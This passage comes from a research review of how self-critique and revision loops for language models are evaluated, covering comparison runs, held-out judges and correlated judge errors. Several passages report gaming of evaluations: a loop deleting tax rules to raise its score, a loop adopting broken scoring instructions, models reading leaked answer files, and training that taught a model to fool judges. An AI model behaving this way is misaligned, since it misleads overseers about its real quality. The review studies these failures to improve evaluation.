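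### Testing the hidden tests

The counts of 90 and 93 are only as trustworthy as the hidden tests. Gozel checked whether the tests missed errors, which would hide a real gap, and whether they required more than the task description did, which would create a false one.

Gozel wrote 16 deliberately faulty programs to see whether the test suites missed errors, and the suites caught 15. They missed a program that reordered its input list, because the relevant test used a list that was already in order. Gozel also looked for unfair requirements by tracing each hidden test to a sentence in the task description. Two tests, discovered only after the runs, had no matching sentence. One of them required a function to leave its input unchanged. Gozel replayed all 1,642 stored solutions and found that neither test had affected the number of high-scoring failures.

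A hidden test also has to catch errors that the visible tests miss. Gozel calls a hidden test "reachable" if some known wrong program passes every visible test but fails the hidden one. Twelve of the 13 hidden tests were reachable.

The interval task had three hidden tests, one of them unjustified, and the winning solutions failed only one. The headline result therefore depends on a single test with randomised inputs. That test is enough to establish the bug, since the intervals 1–2 and 3–4 don't touch, but not to measure overall quality precisely. The study covers four small tasks, one model writing the code and two judges from the same developer. The rule Gozel set in advance for which tasks to include would have excluded all four. The paper discloses this, and also that Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. The runs show that an ordinary set-up can fail in this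 way, but not how often.

### Wrong labels and leaked answers

The answer key can be wrong too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops that rewrote the instructions of models that reviewed contracts and code. A data-processing fault had reversed some labels, so a contract without its required tax clauses was labeled compliant. The reviewing model correctly flagged the omission, but this was scored as an error because it contradicted the key. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the measured score and made the reviews worse.

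A hidden key with a few random errors does much less harm. If 5% of the labels on a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong, measured accuracy is 0.95 × accuracy + 0.05 × (1 − accuracy), so a real gain of 10 points shows up as 9. On average, the errors slightly shrink measured gains but can't create them. If the loop has access to the key, however, it can raise its score by learning to reproduce the wrong labels.

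This reassurance applies only if the errors in the answer key are unrelated to the model's own. If a model wrote the key, a revision may count as a fix because it repeats that model's mistake. Wahi's team tuned a model to agree with human engineers on 15 of the 54 items in Wahi's code-quality benchmark, then had it label the other 39.

The marking program can also fail. In one of Wahi's prototypes, the loop replaced a judge's scoring instructions with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer contained scores, so the program gave everything a 3 out of 5 without reporting an error. Since 3 was close to the average human score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop adopted the broken instructions. The mistake went unnoticed until a person checked.

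Leaked answers can inflate results even more. In some early runs, models could open files from previous evaluations that contained the expected answers. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% in a clean run without file access. One badly written case exposed the leak. Its expected answer reported an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which a model would not do unless it had seen that answer. Wahi now recommends planting an impossible case in every suite and investigating any perfect score.

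Wahi also withholds some cases from the loop and records only the overall pass rate on them. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. The gain on the hidden cases amounts to only two cases, though Wahi considers the result good evidence of a general improvement. The other suites had four to eight hidden cases, or none.

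### From checkable tasks to essays and advice

Essays and advice have no answer key, so people may trust a loop with them because it has worked on maths or code. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The loop raises accuracy on tasks with known answers.
2. It does so because the critic finds faults and the reviser repairs them.
3. The critic can find faults in essays and advice about as well.
4. The reviser can repair those faults without doing as much harm elsewhere in the text.
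5. Therefore, the loop also improves essays and advice.

Accuracy rises on some tasks, such as the logical formulas and competition problems, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gained nothing on difficult multiple-choice questions. Anyone relying on the argument needs results from loops that use the same models and instructions.

It is less clear that finding and repairing faults explains the gains. When Tao and colleagues had models revise their answers to maths questions without being told whether they were right, the models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they evidently had some ability to detect errors. But accuracy hardly changed, because many of the new answers were also wrong.

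The assumption that critics judge open-ended work as well as they judge tasks with known answers has the least support. Tao and colleagues also had models read 908 film reviews and guess the 1-to-10 rating that went with each. The models changed wrong ratings only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones. All five models' ratings became less accurate after revision, while people's ratings improved under the same procedure. Asking the models to agree or disagree with the earlier rating caused part of the loss of accuracy, and more neutral instructions reduced the loss but did not remove it.

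Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern across 23 kinds of task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Two language models rated how easy each kind was to verify, and these ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain from revision. Accuracy rose by 10.1 points on counting objects but fell by 3.4 on recognising sarcasm and by 4.3 on recommending films. These tasks still have answer keys, and neither study tested essay writing, but the results suggest that critics become less useful as checking gets harder, which is the opposite of what the argument depends on.

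Critics can also overlook what a draft leaves out. *RefineBench*, which covers 11 fields, found that reasoning models kept repairing the aspects they had already addressed and missed the rest.

An essay has no count of broken answers that would reveal harm elsewhere in the text. Judges missed the damage when the essay loop added an invented best friend and when the playbook revision dropped 13 facts. Stav and colleagues saw something similar in Codenames, a game in which players give one-word clues and no single clue is correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. But the other four models scored higher after revision, and one of them changed its clue in 85% of turns, so frequent changes aren't always harmful.

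Revision may also help essays more than maths, because a correct maths answer can only stay correct or get worse, whereas almost any first draft of an essay can be improved. Whether revision works on maths is therefore only weak evidence of whether it works on essays.

The argument is much more reliable for the parts of a text that someone can check. Evaluators could write 200 library requests, each with a list of required facts, and count how many facts each round adds or loses. In the original example, the first round corrected three facts and the second made one wrong. These counts would measure completeness directly, but not tone.

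### Google's check of a self-run rating

Google's Co-Scientist takes a measure used on questions with checkable answers and applies it to open ones. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Towards an AI co-scientist*, describes a system of Gemini models that propose, criticise and refine scientific hypotheses. The system also compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each one an Elo rating, which rises with each win and rises more for beating a highly rated opponent. Because the system runs these comparisons itself, the rating is a kind of critic score.

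To test the rating, the team used GPQA diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. They grouped Co-Scientist's answers into 50-point rating ranges and calculated the accuracy of each group. To check whether high ratings had simply gone to answers to easy questions, they had Gemini 2.0 answer each question 32 times and calculated its accuracy on each group's questions. Co-Scientist's accuracy tended to rise with the rating, and its top-rated answers were right 78.4% of the time. Higher-ranked answers to the same question were also more often right on average, which matters more for choosing between drafts.

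The evidence that refinement improves the answers is weaker. On the 134 of 150 questions where a refined answer ranked first, the best refined answer was right 75.4% of the time and the best unrefined one 70.9%. The 95% interval for the difference is −2 to 11 points, which includes zero. The comparison also leaves out the other 16 questions, where no refined answer ranked first and refinement may well have done worst.

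The team also tracked the rating on 203 research goals, most of them open questions in biomedicine, and it kept rising as the system ran. This indicates better hypotheses only if the rating follows quality there as it does on GPQA, and another of the team's tests gives some reason for doubt. They built 200 research questions from recent biology preprints, with the published hypotheses as the answer key, and measured how well the system's review scores separated right proposals from wrong ones. They used AUC, the probability that a right proposal scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is equal to guessing. Standard reviews achieved 0.629 on GPQA but only 0.521 on the preprint questions. Giving the reviewer extra guidance raised these figures to 0.634 and 0.597.

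Review scores differ from Elo ratings, and the tournament may be a better test of open hypotheses than a single review. On the preprint questions, refinement raised the average quality of the best proposal from 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10, with an interval for the gain from 0.05 to 1.7 points. Experts who compared proposals for 11 research goals without knowing their source preferred Co-Scientist's to those of other AI systems, and laboratory tests supported some of the drugs it suggested. These results are good evidence that the system can produce useful hypotheses, but experts would need to compare hypotheses from the start of a run with higher-rated ones from late in the run to establish that the later ones are better.

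## Comparing the loop with revision that gets no critique

An answer key or a panel of readers can show that a loop improved a text, but not that the critique caused the improvement. Measuring the critique's effect requires a comparison run in which the same process revises the same drafts with the critique removed or replaced.

Suppose readers give the library notices 4.0 on average before revision and 5.2 after one round with a critic. If the same notices reach 5.0 when the reviser gets no critique, the loop gained 1.2 points but the critique contributed only 0.2. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) defines this contribution as a subtraction:

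contribution of the critique = score with the critic − score without the critic

The same models write and revise in both runs, with and without critique. Both scores should come from an independent measure. The paper uses a very small critic, Qwen3-0.6B, to test whether even a weak critic adds anything to an extra revision pass.

### Four kinds of comparison run

Removing the critique controls for the extra pass but not for everything else that could explain a gain.

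| Comparison run | What the reviser gets | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | The draft and an instruction to improve it | A second pass alone would have helped as much |
| Placebo critique | A critique written for another draft, or generic remarks in the same format | Any text that looked like a critique would have helped as much |
| Fresh samples at equal cost | The original request, as many times as the loop's budget allows | The extra computing would have helped as much |
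| Repeat of the same setting | Exactly what it got before | Chance would have produced as large a difference |

*Form, Not Content?* (2026) uses "placebo" for feedback that keeps its usual format but either omits the information about errors or takes it from a different task. In the library's case, the reviser of the closure notice might receive a critique that was written for a book-sale notice and asks for prices. If the closure notice improves as much with this critique as with its own, the improvement doesn't depend on what the critic found in it.

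A mismatched critique can also make a revision worse, for example by leading the reviser to add prices to a closure notice. The real critique could then beat the placebo without beating no critique at all, so evaluators need to test against both. *iFlip* (2026) tests its loop with no feedback and with random feedback. The loop edits texts so that they no longer fit their original label. Without feedback, it already scored 0.964 on film reviews, which left feedback almost no room to help, but it scored only 0.508 on one harder task.

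The runs should also have the same number of passes. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) starts with answers that a model has already revised once without feedback, then compares a second revision with user feedback to a second revision without it. But it includes only requests where feedback had already worked and revision without feedback had failed. That selection favours feedback, so the comparison can't show how much feedback helps with an ordinary request.

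### A critic that could not see the instructions

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses to prompts from IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check. The prompts contained 1,664 constraints on things such as length, format and keywords. Each model revised its own responses once, with the instructions still visible. The critic, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw each response either alone or with the instructions.

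| Feedback to the reviser | Change in pass rate (points) | Constraints fixed | Constraints broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic that saw only the response | −14.5 | 90 | 331 |
| No critique, only an instruction to revise | +2.5 | 98 | 56 |
| Critic that also saw the instructions | +3.8 | about 128 | 64 |
| The same critic, limited to naming constraints | +0.9 | about 93 | 78 |
| Perfect list of the failed constraints | +5.9 | about 111 | 13 |

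The approximate counts follow from the other two columns. With the uninformed critic, the revisers fixed about as many constraints as they did without a critique, but they broke six times as many. The critic had wrongly criticised 185 of the 331 broken constraints. It had not mentioned the other 146, which the revisers broke while editing something else.

The informed critic's loop improved the responses by 3.8 points, but revision without a critique gained 2.5, so only 1.3 points can be credited to the critique. On a subset of 300 responses, revision without a critique gained more than the critic's loop, 5.9 points against 4.8. Kumar and colleagues therefore don't claim that informed critiques work better than no critique on this task.

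On the same 300 responses, the researchers ran three rounds of revision with fresh critiques in each round. With the uninformed critic, the pass rate fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then to 70.6% and 68.3%. With the informed critic, it rose by 4.8, 2.5 and 0.2 points, reaching about 92.6%. Revision without a critique ended at 89.9%. The informed critic's lead depended on combining three critiques of each response. With only one critique, the loop ended at 87.4%, below revision without a critique.

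The form of the feedback mattered too. When the reviser received only a score from 1 to 5, the pass rate rose by 3.6 points, compared with 5.9 points without any feedback. A score alone doesn't identify what to change. This casts doubt on whether showing the reviser the critic score helps, although the experiment didn't test a score combined with comments.

Most real critics see more than the uninformed one did. In a more realistic test, the critic saw the user's request with all the constraints removed, as if they were in a separate set of instructions. The pass rate still fell by 8.0 points, and by 8.0 and 8.4 points in two repeats. When the critic saw a random 63% of the constraints, the pass rate rose by 4.2 points, nearly as much as the 4.8 points it rose when the critic saw all of them. When the reviser acted only on the uninformed critic's most serious complaint, the pass rate fell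 by 3.8 points instead of 10.1.

### When revision without critique does the most harm

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on 300 HaluEval questions, whose answers depend on supplied background facts, and 300 GSM8K school maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote and revised the answers. On HaluEval, the uninformed critic saw the question but not the facts, and on GSM8K it saw the solution but not the problem. The researchers also tried a second critic, Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the change in points after one round. The IFEval figures use the 300-response subset.

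| Feedback | IFEval | HaluEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | +5.9 | −3.0 | −19.3 |
| Gemini, uninformed | −12.0 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Gemini, informed | +4.8 | +1.3 | −2.0 |
| Haiku, uninformed | −9.2 | −7.3 | −3.7 |
| Haiku, informed | +7.1 | +15.7 | +5.7 |
| Perfect verdict or error list | +7.4 | +4.7 | +3.0 |

On arithmetic, revising without a critique did the most damage, making 69 of the 265 correct solutions wrong. Accuracy with the uninformed critics was 15.6 points higher than in that run, but still lower than before revision. Because a critique can be better than no critique even in a loop that isn't worth using, evaluators have to report the change from round 0 as well as the difference from the comparison run.

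Kumar and colleagues suggest that a reviser can check a constraint by rereading the instruction but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation, so pressure to revise leads to needless changes. Another possible explanation is that the loop left an answer alone when the critic found no fault, while the run without a critique revised every answer. Some of the critics' advantage may therefore come from deciding which answers to revise, not from the content of their comments. One could separate these effects by having the reviser rework exactly the drafts that the critic faulted, without showing it the comments.

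The perfect verdict benefits from the same kind of decision. On HaluEval and GSM8K, it indicates only that an answer is wrong, and right answers stay unchanged, much as they did when Huang and colleagues used the answer key to stop their loop. Haiku's informed critiques produced larger gains than this verdict on both datasets, probably because they also described the error.

The informed Haiku critiques raised all three pass rates, and every gain stayed positive in two repeats of each run. On IFEval, the gains across the three runs ranged from 5.0 to 7.1 points, close to the 5.9 points gained by revision without a critique, so the critiques clearly helped only on the other two datasets. Even there, Haiku may have supplied facts or solutions that the smaller Llama model didn't have, so the result doesn't show that a model would benefit as much from criticising its own work.

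All three authors work at a company, Hosho. They recorded their predictions only in a private repository, without an outside timestamp, so readers can't verify when the predictions were made. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the thresholds they had set and 50 went in the expected direction. They correctly predicted that the uninformed critic would do harm and that the harm would grow over three rounds, but their predicted ranking of the five kinds of feedback on IFEval was wrong. They added the runs with hidden constraints and with Haiku later and had made no predictions for them. The fixed and broken counts are stronger evidence than the theory behind the predictions, because a program checked the outputs on IFEval and GSM8K.

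### Replacing the content of the feedback

None of these runs used a placebo, but *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used one in an experiment on repairing code. Three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, attempted a set of Python tasks. İşcan then selected 290 model-task pairs in which all eight attempts had failed the public tests. In each condition, the model wrote four more programs, and the task counted as solved if at least one passed both the public tests and a hidden set.

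| What the model saw besides the task | Tasks solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed code | 8 |
| Its failed code and generic remarks | 11 |
| Its failed code and up to six failed tests | 26 |

The generic remarks, which served as the placebo, matched the test results in template and number but contained no information about the error. In all three conditions with failed code, the model also got an instruction to write a corrected, different solution.

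The model solved 18 more tasks when it saw the test results with its failed code than when it saw the failed code alone, and 15 more than when it saw the code with the placebo, so the content of the feedback seems to have mattered. But it did equally well when it started again without seeing its failed code or any feedback. Showing it the failed code had reduced the number of tasks it solved, and adding the test results only made up for that. Someone who had compared the test results only with the failed code alone would have concluded that feedback more than tripled the number of solved tasks.

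İşcan cautions that an equal count doesn't prove the two approaches are equally good. In a separate sample of 60 tasks, the comparison with the placebo also changed direction. The prompts differed in length, and these models had already failed repeatedly on the tasks, so fresh attempts may compare differently with revision for stronger models or easier tasks. For a text loop, the equivalent test is to have the model write a new notice from the original request, without seeing its first draft.

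### Spending the same budget on fresh attempts

A loop with three rounds calls the model seven times, once for the first draft and twice per round. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tests whether those calls could achieve more if used differently. It compares Self-Refine with repeated sampling, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen.

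Mirzaei tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 150 problems from each of GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems, without giving any method access to the correct answers. He counted the tokens, or pieces of text, that each method generated, including the critiques. With the smallest model, Self-Refine used 1,784 tokens per GSM8K problem, about as many as six separate answers. He estimated the accuracy of sampling at any token count by generating 16 answers per problem and repeatedly drawing smaller groups from them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

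| Model and task | One answer | Self-Refine | Repeated sampling at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

Self-Refine generated about five or six times as much text as a single answer but was never more accurate. Repeated sampling was better in every setting. Three of the six differences remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several methods, including both for the largest model. Parts of the paper's text still give counts from an earlier version with fewer comparisons. These are small models working on maths, so the results don't establish what a current frontier model would gain.

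Counting only generated text also favours the loop, because it leaves out the drafts that the critic and reviser reread in every round. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) instead estimates compute as twice the model's parameter count multiplied by the total number of tokens it reads and writes. Mirzaei couldn't redo the Self-Refine comparison this way because he had not stored the intermediate critiques.

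Reflexion, another method tested, retries only when the model judges its own answer to be wrong. The smallest model judged all its answers correct, so it never made a second attempt. Evaluators should therefore record how many drafts a loop revised before crediting or blaming the critique.

Counting answers doesn't work for essays and notices, because eight library notices have no most common answer. A person or model has to choose one, and a model may choose badly. When Mirzaei had a model pick the best of eight maths solutions, it did worse than counting answers by 5.3 to 17.3 points for the two smaller models. For the largest, the difference was 2.0 points or less and could be chance. The evaluators could let the loop's critic choose among the fresh drafts, then have readers compare its choice with the loop's final draft. Cayir and colleagues did something similar, using GPT-4 to compare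 their loop's answers with the best of ten unrevised ones. If the critic chooses poorly, the comparison will make fresh drafts look worse than they are, so readers should also score a random fresh draft.

### When the critique contains the marking scheme

A critique can also help simply because the critic knows what the evaluators want. *RefineBench* makes this measurable. Its 1,000 problems, which include law and humanities essays, each come with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. An answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it satisfies every item. The benchmark compares self-refinement, in which a model revises without feedback, with guided refinement, in which it learns which items its last answer failed. Each test lasts up to five turns, including the first answer.

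For two models, the researchers added a condition in which the model received the checklist but not the verdicts on its answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed. The last three columns show results from the fifth turn.

| Model | First answer | No feedback | Checklist only | Failed items named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |

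When feedback named the failed checklist items, Gemini finished 63.4 points higher than it did without feedback. The checklist alone accounted for 44.5 of those points and a similar share of Llama's advantage. Most of the benefit of guided feedback therefore came from learning the criteria, which doesn't require a critic.

Guided feedback comes from the same checklist that scores the answer, so the high scores show that a model can follow precise instructions, not that a critic could have written them. When the researchers revealed only half the checklist, models fixed the items they were told about but still struggled with the rest. A model's own critic would have to find the unrevealed items without help.

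For a fair comparison, the reviser that gets no critique should still have the rubric. If the library's critic has a list of three required facts and the reviser doesn't, the critique may help only because it passes on the list. Putting the list in the original request would take less compute.

### How much two identical runs differ

Comparison runs can also differ by chance. Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, using a system that proposes biological explanations for unexpected experimental findings. For each of four confidential cases, they kept the same five opening hypotheses and ran the rest of the process with zero, one or five rounds of critique. They ran each setting five times per case, for 60 runs in total.

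A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, compared matched hypotheses from two runs without knowing how many rounds had produced them, and decided whether they described the same mechanism. The divergence between two runs is the share of pairs with different mechanisms. To separate the effect of more critique from chance, Byun and colleagues calculated:

extra divergence = average divergence between runs at different depths − average divergence between runs at the same depth

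In the first case, repeated runs without critique never differed in mechanism, while repeated runs with one round of critique differed in 58% of pairs, so the average for runs at the same depth was 29%. Runs without critique differed from runs with one round in about 64% of pairs, an extra divergence of about 35 points over that average.

Across the four cases, moving from zero rounds to one produced an average of 34.5 points of extra divergence. Moving from one round to five produced only 1.3 points, which is well within chance. Repeating the one-round setting changed the hypotheses about as much as moving to five rounds did. Someone who had run the system only once at each depth would have found different mechanisms in more than half of the pairs in the first case, and might have credited the four additional rounds.

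Two other judge models gave similar results, but the measured change still depends on the judge's definition of a mechanism. When the researchers replaced the first step of an explanation, Opus labeled between 38% and 96% of the results different, depending on its instructions.

These figures measure how much the hypotheses changed, not whether they got better. The model that proposed the hypotheses conceded 61% of the critic's demands, so it did respond to the critiques, but nobody knew which mechanisms were correct. The first round could have replaced good explanations with bad ones and produced the same 34.5 points. Experts could score the hypotheses from all 60 runs for quality without knowing each run's depth. If scores after one round exceeded scores without critique by more than the variation between repeated runs, that would be evidence of a real gain.

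## Judges that take no part in the loop

Few teams can afford to pay experts to read every draft. When a task also has no answer key, evaluators usually have another language model score the drafts. They can make it a held-out judge, whose verdicts are never used to write critiques, choose drafts, decide when to stop or tune the loop.

The loop can't adapt to a held-out judge's verdicts directly, but the judge may still make the same mistakes as the critic. Its place outside the loop is only one of four respects in which it can be independent:

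1. It has not seen the dialogue. It reads a draft without the critiques, the earlier versions or the loop's scores.
2. It is a different model from the critic and the reviser.
3. It has its own evidence, such as a reference work, a test result or an answer that it worked out before reading the draft.
4. Nobody has used its verdicts to tune the loop or to select anything in it.

A second copy of the critic that scores finished library notices is independent only in the first and last respects. A stronger model from another company is also independent in the second. Neither judge has any evidence about the notices beyond what the critic had.

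### A judge whose scores stay outside the dialogue

*When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a loop called SCALAR and tests it on three textbook problems in quantum field theory and string theory. One model attempts a problem, a critic comments, and a judge scores the attempt out of 100 and passes or fails it. The judge's scores never enter the dialogue, so the researchers could have other judges score the stored transcripts without running the loop again.

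Some results depended on the judge. With a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as both solver and critic, the average score given by QwQ-32B rose from 67.3 for first attempts to 80.7 for last ones. Rescoring by other judges also showed improvement. But on the string theory problem, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a passing solution in about 1% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge and in 31% with QwQ as judge. Whether the larger DeepSeek model did better than a smaller one also depended on the judge. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the gain than for its size or any ranking of models.

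In the runs where Haiku solved the problems, Sonnet was the original judge and QwQ rescored the transcripts. The two judges differed in how independent they were.

| Respect | Sonnet, original judge | QwQ, rescoring judge |
|---|---|---|
| Has not seen the dialogue | No, it read the critic's comments | No, it read the same transcripts |
| Is a different model | No, Sonnet was also the critic | Yes |
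| Has its own evidence | A reference solution, which the critic also had | The same reference solution |
| Never used to tune or select | No, its pass verdict ended the run | Yes |

Because a pass from Sonnet ended the run, a lucky pass became the final score. QwQ's scores don't have this selection effect, since QwQ didn't affect when the runs stopped. But QwQ also read the critic's comments, which might have influenced how it scored the solution.

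The judge and the critic both had the reference solution, though the critic was instructed not to reveal it. Access to the solution makes the judge's verdicts more reliable, but the gains only show what a solver can do with help from a critic that has the answer. A critic without it might help much less.

### Wrong answers that passed judges from three families

Using a different model as the judge is the most common precaution, and Zhou tested how much it helps. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems and judged them itself without seeing the correct answers. Training then moved the model towards the answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. After two cycles, the model accepted 94% of its own answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%.

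As a control, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key instead of those the model accepted. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. The inflation therefore came from training on the model's own verdicts, not from the training method.

Zhou next gave the answers from before and after training to judges that had not been used in training. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers each judge accepted, then the percentage of right answers it accepted after training. The last percentage is calculated from the published error rates.

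| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Right answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1 | 90.6 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 | 93.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 | 65.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 | 96.9 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8 | 55.2 | 63.8 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, even though training used only Qwen3-4B's verdicts. Llama looks the most resistant, but it also rejected a third of the right answers.

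The panel accepted an answer only if all three judges did, which is the strictest way to combine their verdicts. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in its best run, barely fewer than Llama did alone, and an average of 65% over three runs. Given the acceptance rates in the table, an answer that all three judges accepted had about a 31% chance of being right before training and 22% afterwards. An answer picked at random had a 20% chance, so after training, unanimous approval was almost no evidence that an answer was right.

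Training against the whole panel raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, averaged over three runs on a smaller set of problems. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in that training, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. A judge can therefore formally count as held out and still lose most of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

These experiments changed a model's weights, which a critique-and-revise loop doesn't do. But Zhou found a similar effect from selection alone. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When the judge chose among all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. When the larger Qwen3-8B judged the same programs,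 the gap still reached 38 points.

The size of the main result depends on Zhou's unusual choice to keep accuracy low by having the model answer without first working through the problem. With reasoning allowed, the model and others in its family started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the final gap was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions on which the model started at 89%, the judge slightly underrated the answers.

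The judges may still have been unreliable in those cases. In one test with reasoning allowed, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were few wrong answers. The main result also comes from small models, and nobody has shown that a few rounds of revision optimize against a judge as strongly as this training did.

### Why hiding the dialogue worked for essays

In Pan and colleagues' essay study, a second copy of GPT-3.5 that had not seen the dialogue gave scores that stayed close to the human raters'. Zhou's judges had not seen any dialogue either, and several were different models, yet they accepted most of the wrong answers. The results are compatible if the errors had different causes.

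In the essay loop, the critic read its own earlier advice and the revisions that followed it. If this history led it to overrate the essays, a reader without the history would not make the same error. The loop also kept every revision, rather than selecting those the critic approved of. In Zhou's experiments, however, training had selected answers that looked right to a judge. The misleading features were in the answers themselves, so every judge read them.

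If this explanation is right, hiding the dialogue should help most in loops that keep every revision, and less in loops that choose the highest-scoring of many drafts. Neither study tested that prediction.

### How often models make the same mistake

Zhou's panel failed because its members accepted many of the same wrong answers. If they had erred independently, they would have unanimously accepted about 47% of the wrong answers instead of 55%. Larger studies show that such overlap is common even when no loop has selected the answers.

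In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In a dataset of 71 models and about 14,000 questions with four options each, the two models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

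Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they had the data, architecture. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more like those of other strong models.

Some of this agreement has innocent explanations. One wrong option may tempt nearly all models and people. If the answer key is wrong, two models that give the correct answer will count as making the same mistake. This would particularly affect accurate models, because wrong keys account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

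Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such similarity affects judging. They measured how much two models' answers agree beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The result is 0 for models that agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 for models that always agree. The researchers then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice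 versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

If one model writes both the first draft and the revisions, a judge's preference for text like its own cancels out when it raises both scores equally. It inflates the gain only if revision makes the text more like the judge's own. This is a particular risk when a model revises text written by a person, because the preference may raise the scores of the later drafts but not the first.

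More recent models also share errors on open-ended text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. The judges scored essays, dialogue replies and other texts against rubrics. On all seven sets of texts with graded ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with human ratings. For learners' essays, average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

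Jev is designed differently from the other judges but made much the same mistakes. When it was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that noisy human labels could explain some of the agreement between judges. The judges' shared strictness could also explain some of it, since they mostly gave lower ratings than people did.

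Agreement between judges is weak evidence of quality when their errors overlap. Suppose half of all revisions improve a notice, and each judge approves 80% of the real improvements and 40% of the other revisions. One judge's approval raises the chance that a revision is an improvement from 50% to 67%. If three judges err independently, approval from all three raises that chance to 89%. If the second and third judges always repeat the first one's verdict, it stays at 67%. Real panels fall between these two cases, and evaluators need to test a panel on drafts of known quality to find out where it falls.

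Disagreement is often more informative, because it shows evaluators which drafts to check.

### Having the judge answer first

A judge can also get its own evidence by solving the problem before it evaluates a candidate solution. In commit-first judging, the judge must write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer, and it accepts the candidate answer only if the two match.

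This requirement made a large difference in Zhou's experiments. When told to solve the problem independently and reject when in doubt, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to state its own answer first, with the candidate still in view, it accepted 1.2%, or about one wrong answer in a sample of 128 problems. In a larger test on all 1,319 problems, the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate, which passed only if it matched the judge's answer. This let through 1.0% of the wrong answers from the trained model and 97% of the right ones.

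The reason is simple. If a judge works out its answer without influence from the candidate, it can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake itself. Zhou turns this into an upper limit:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

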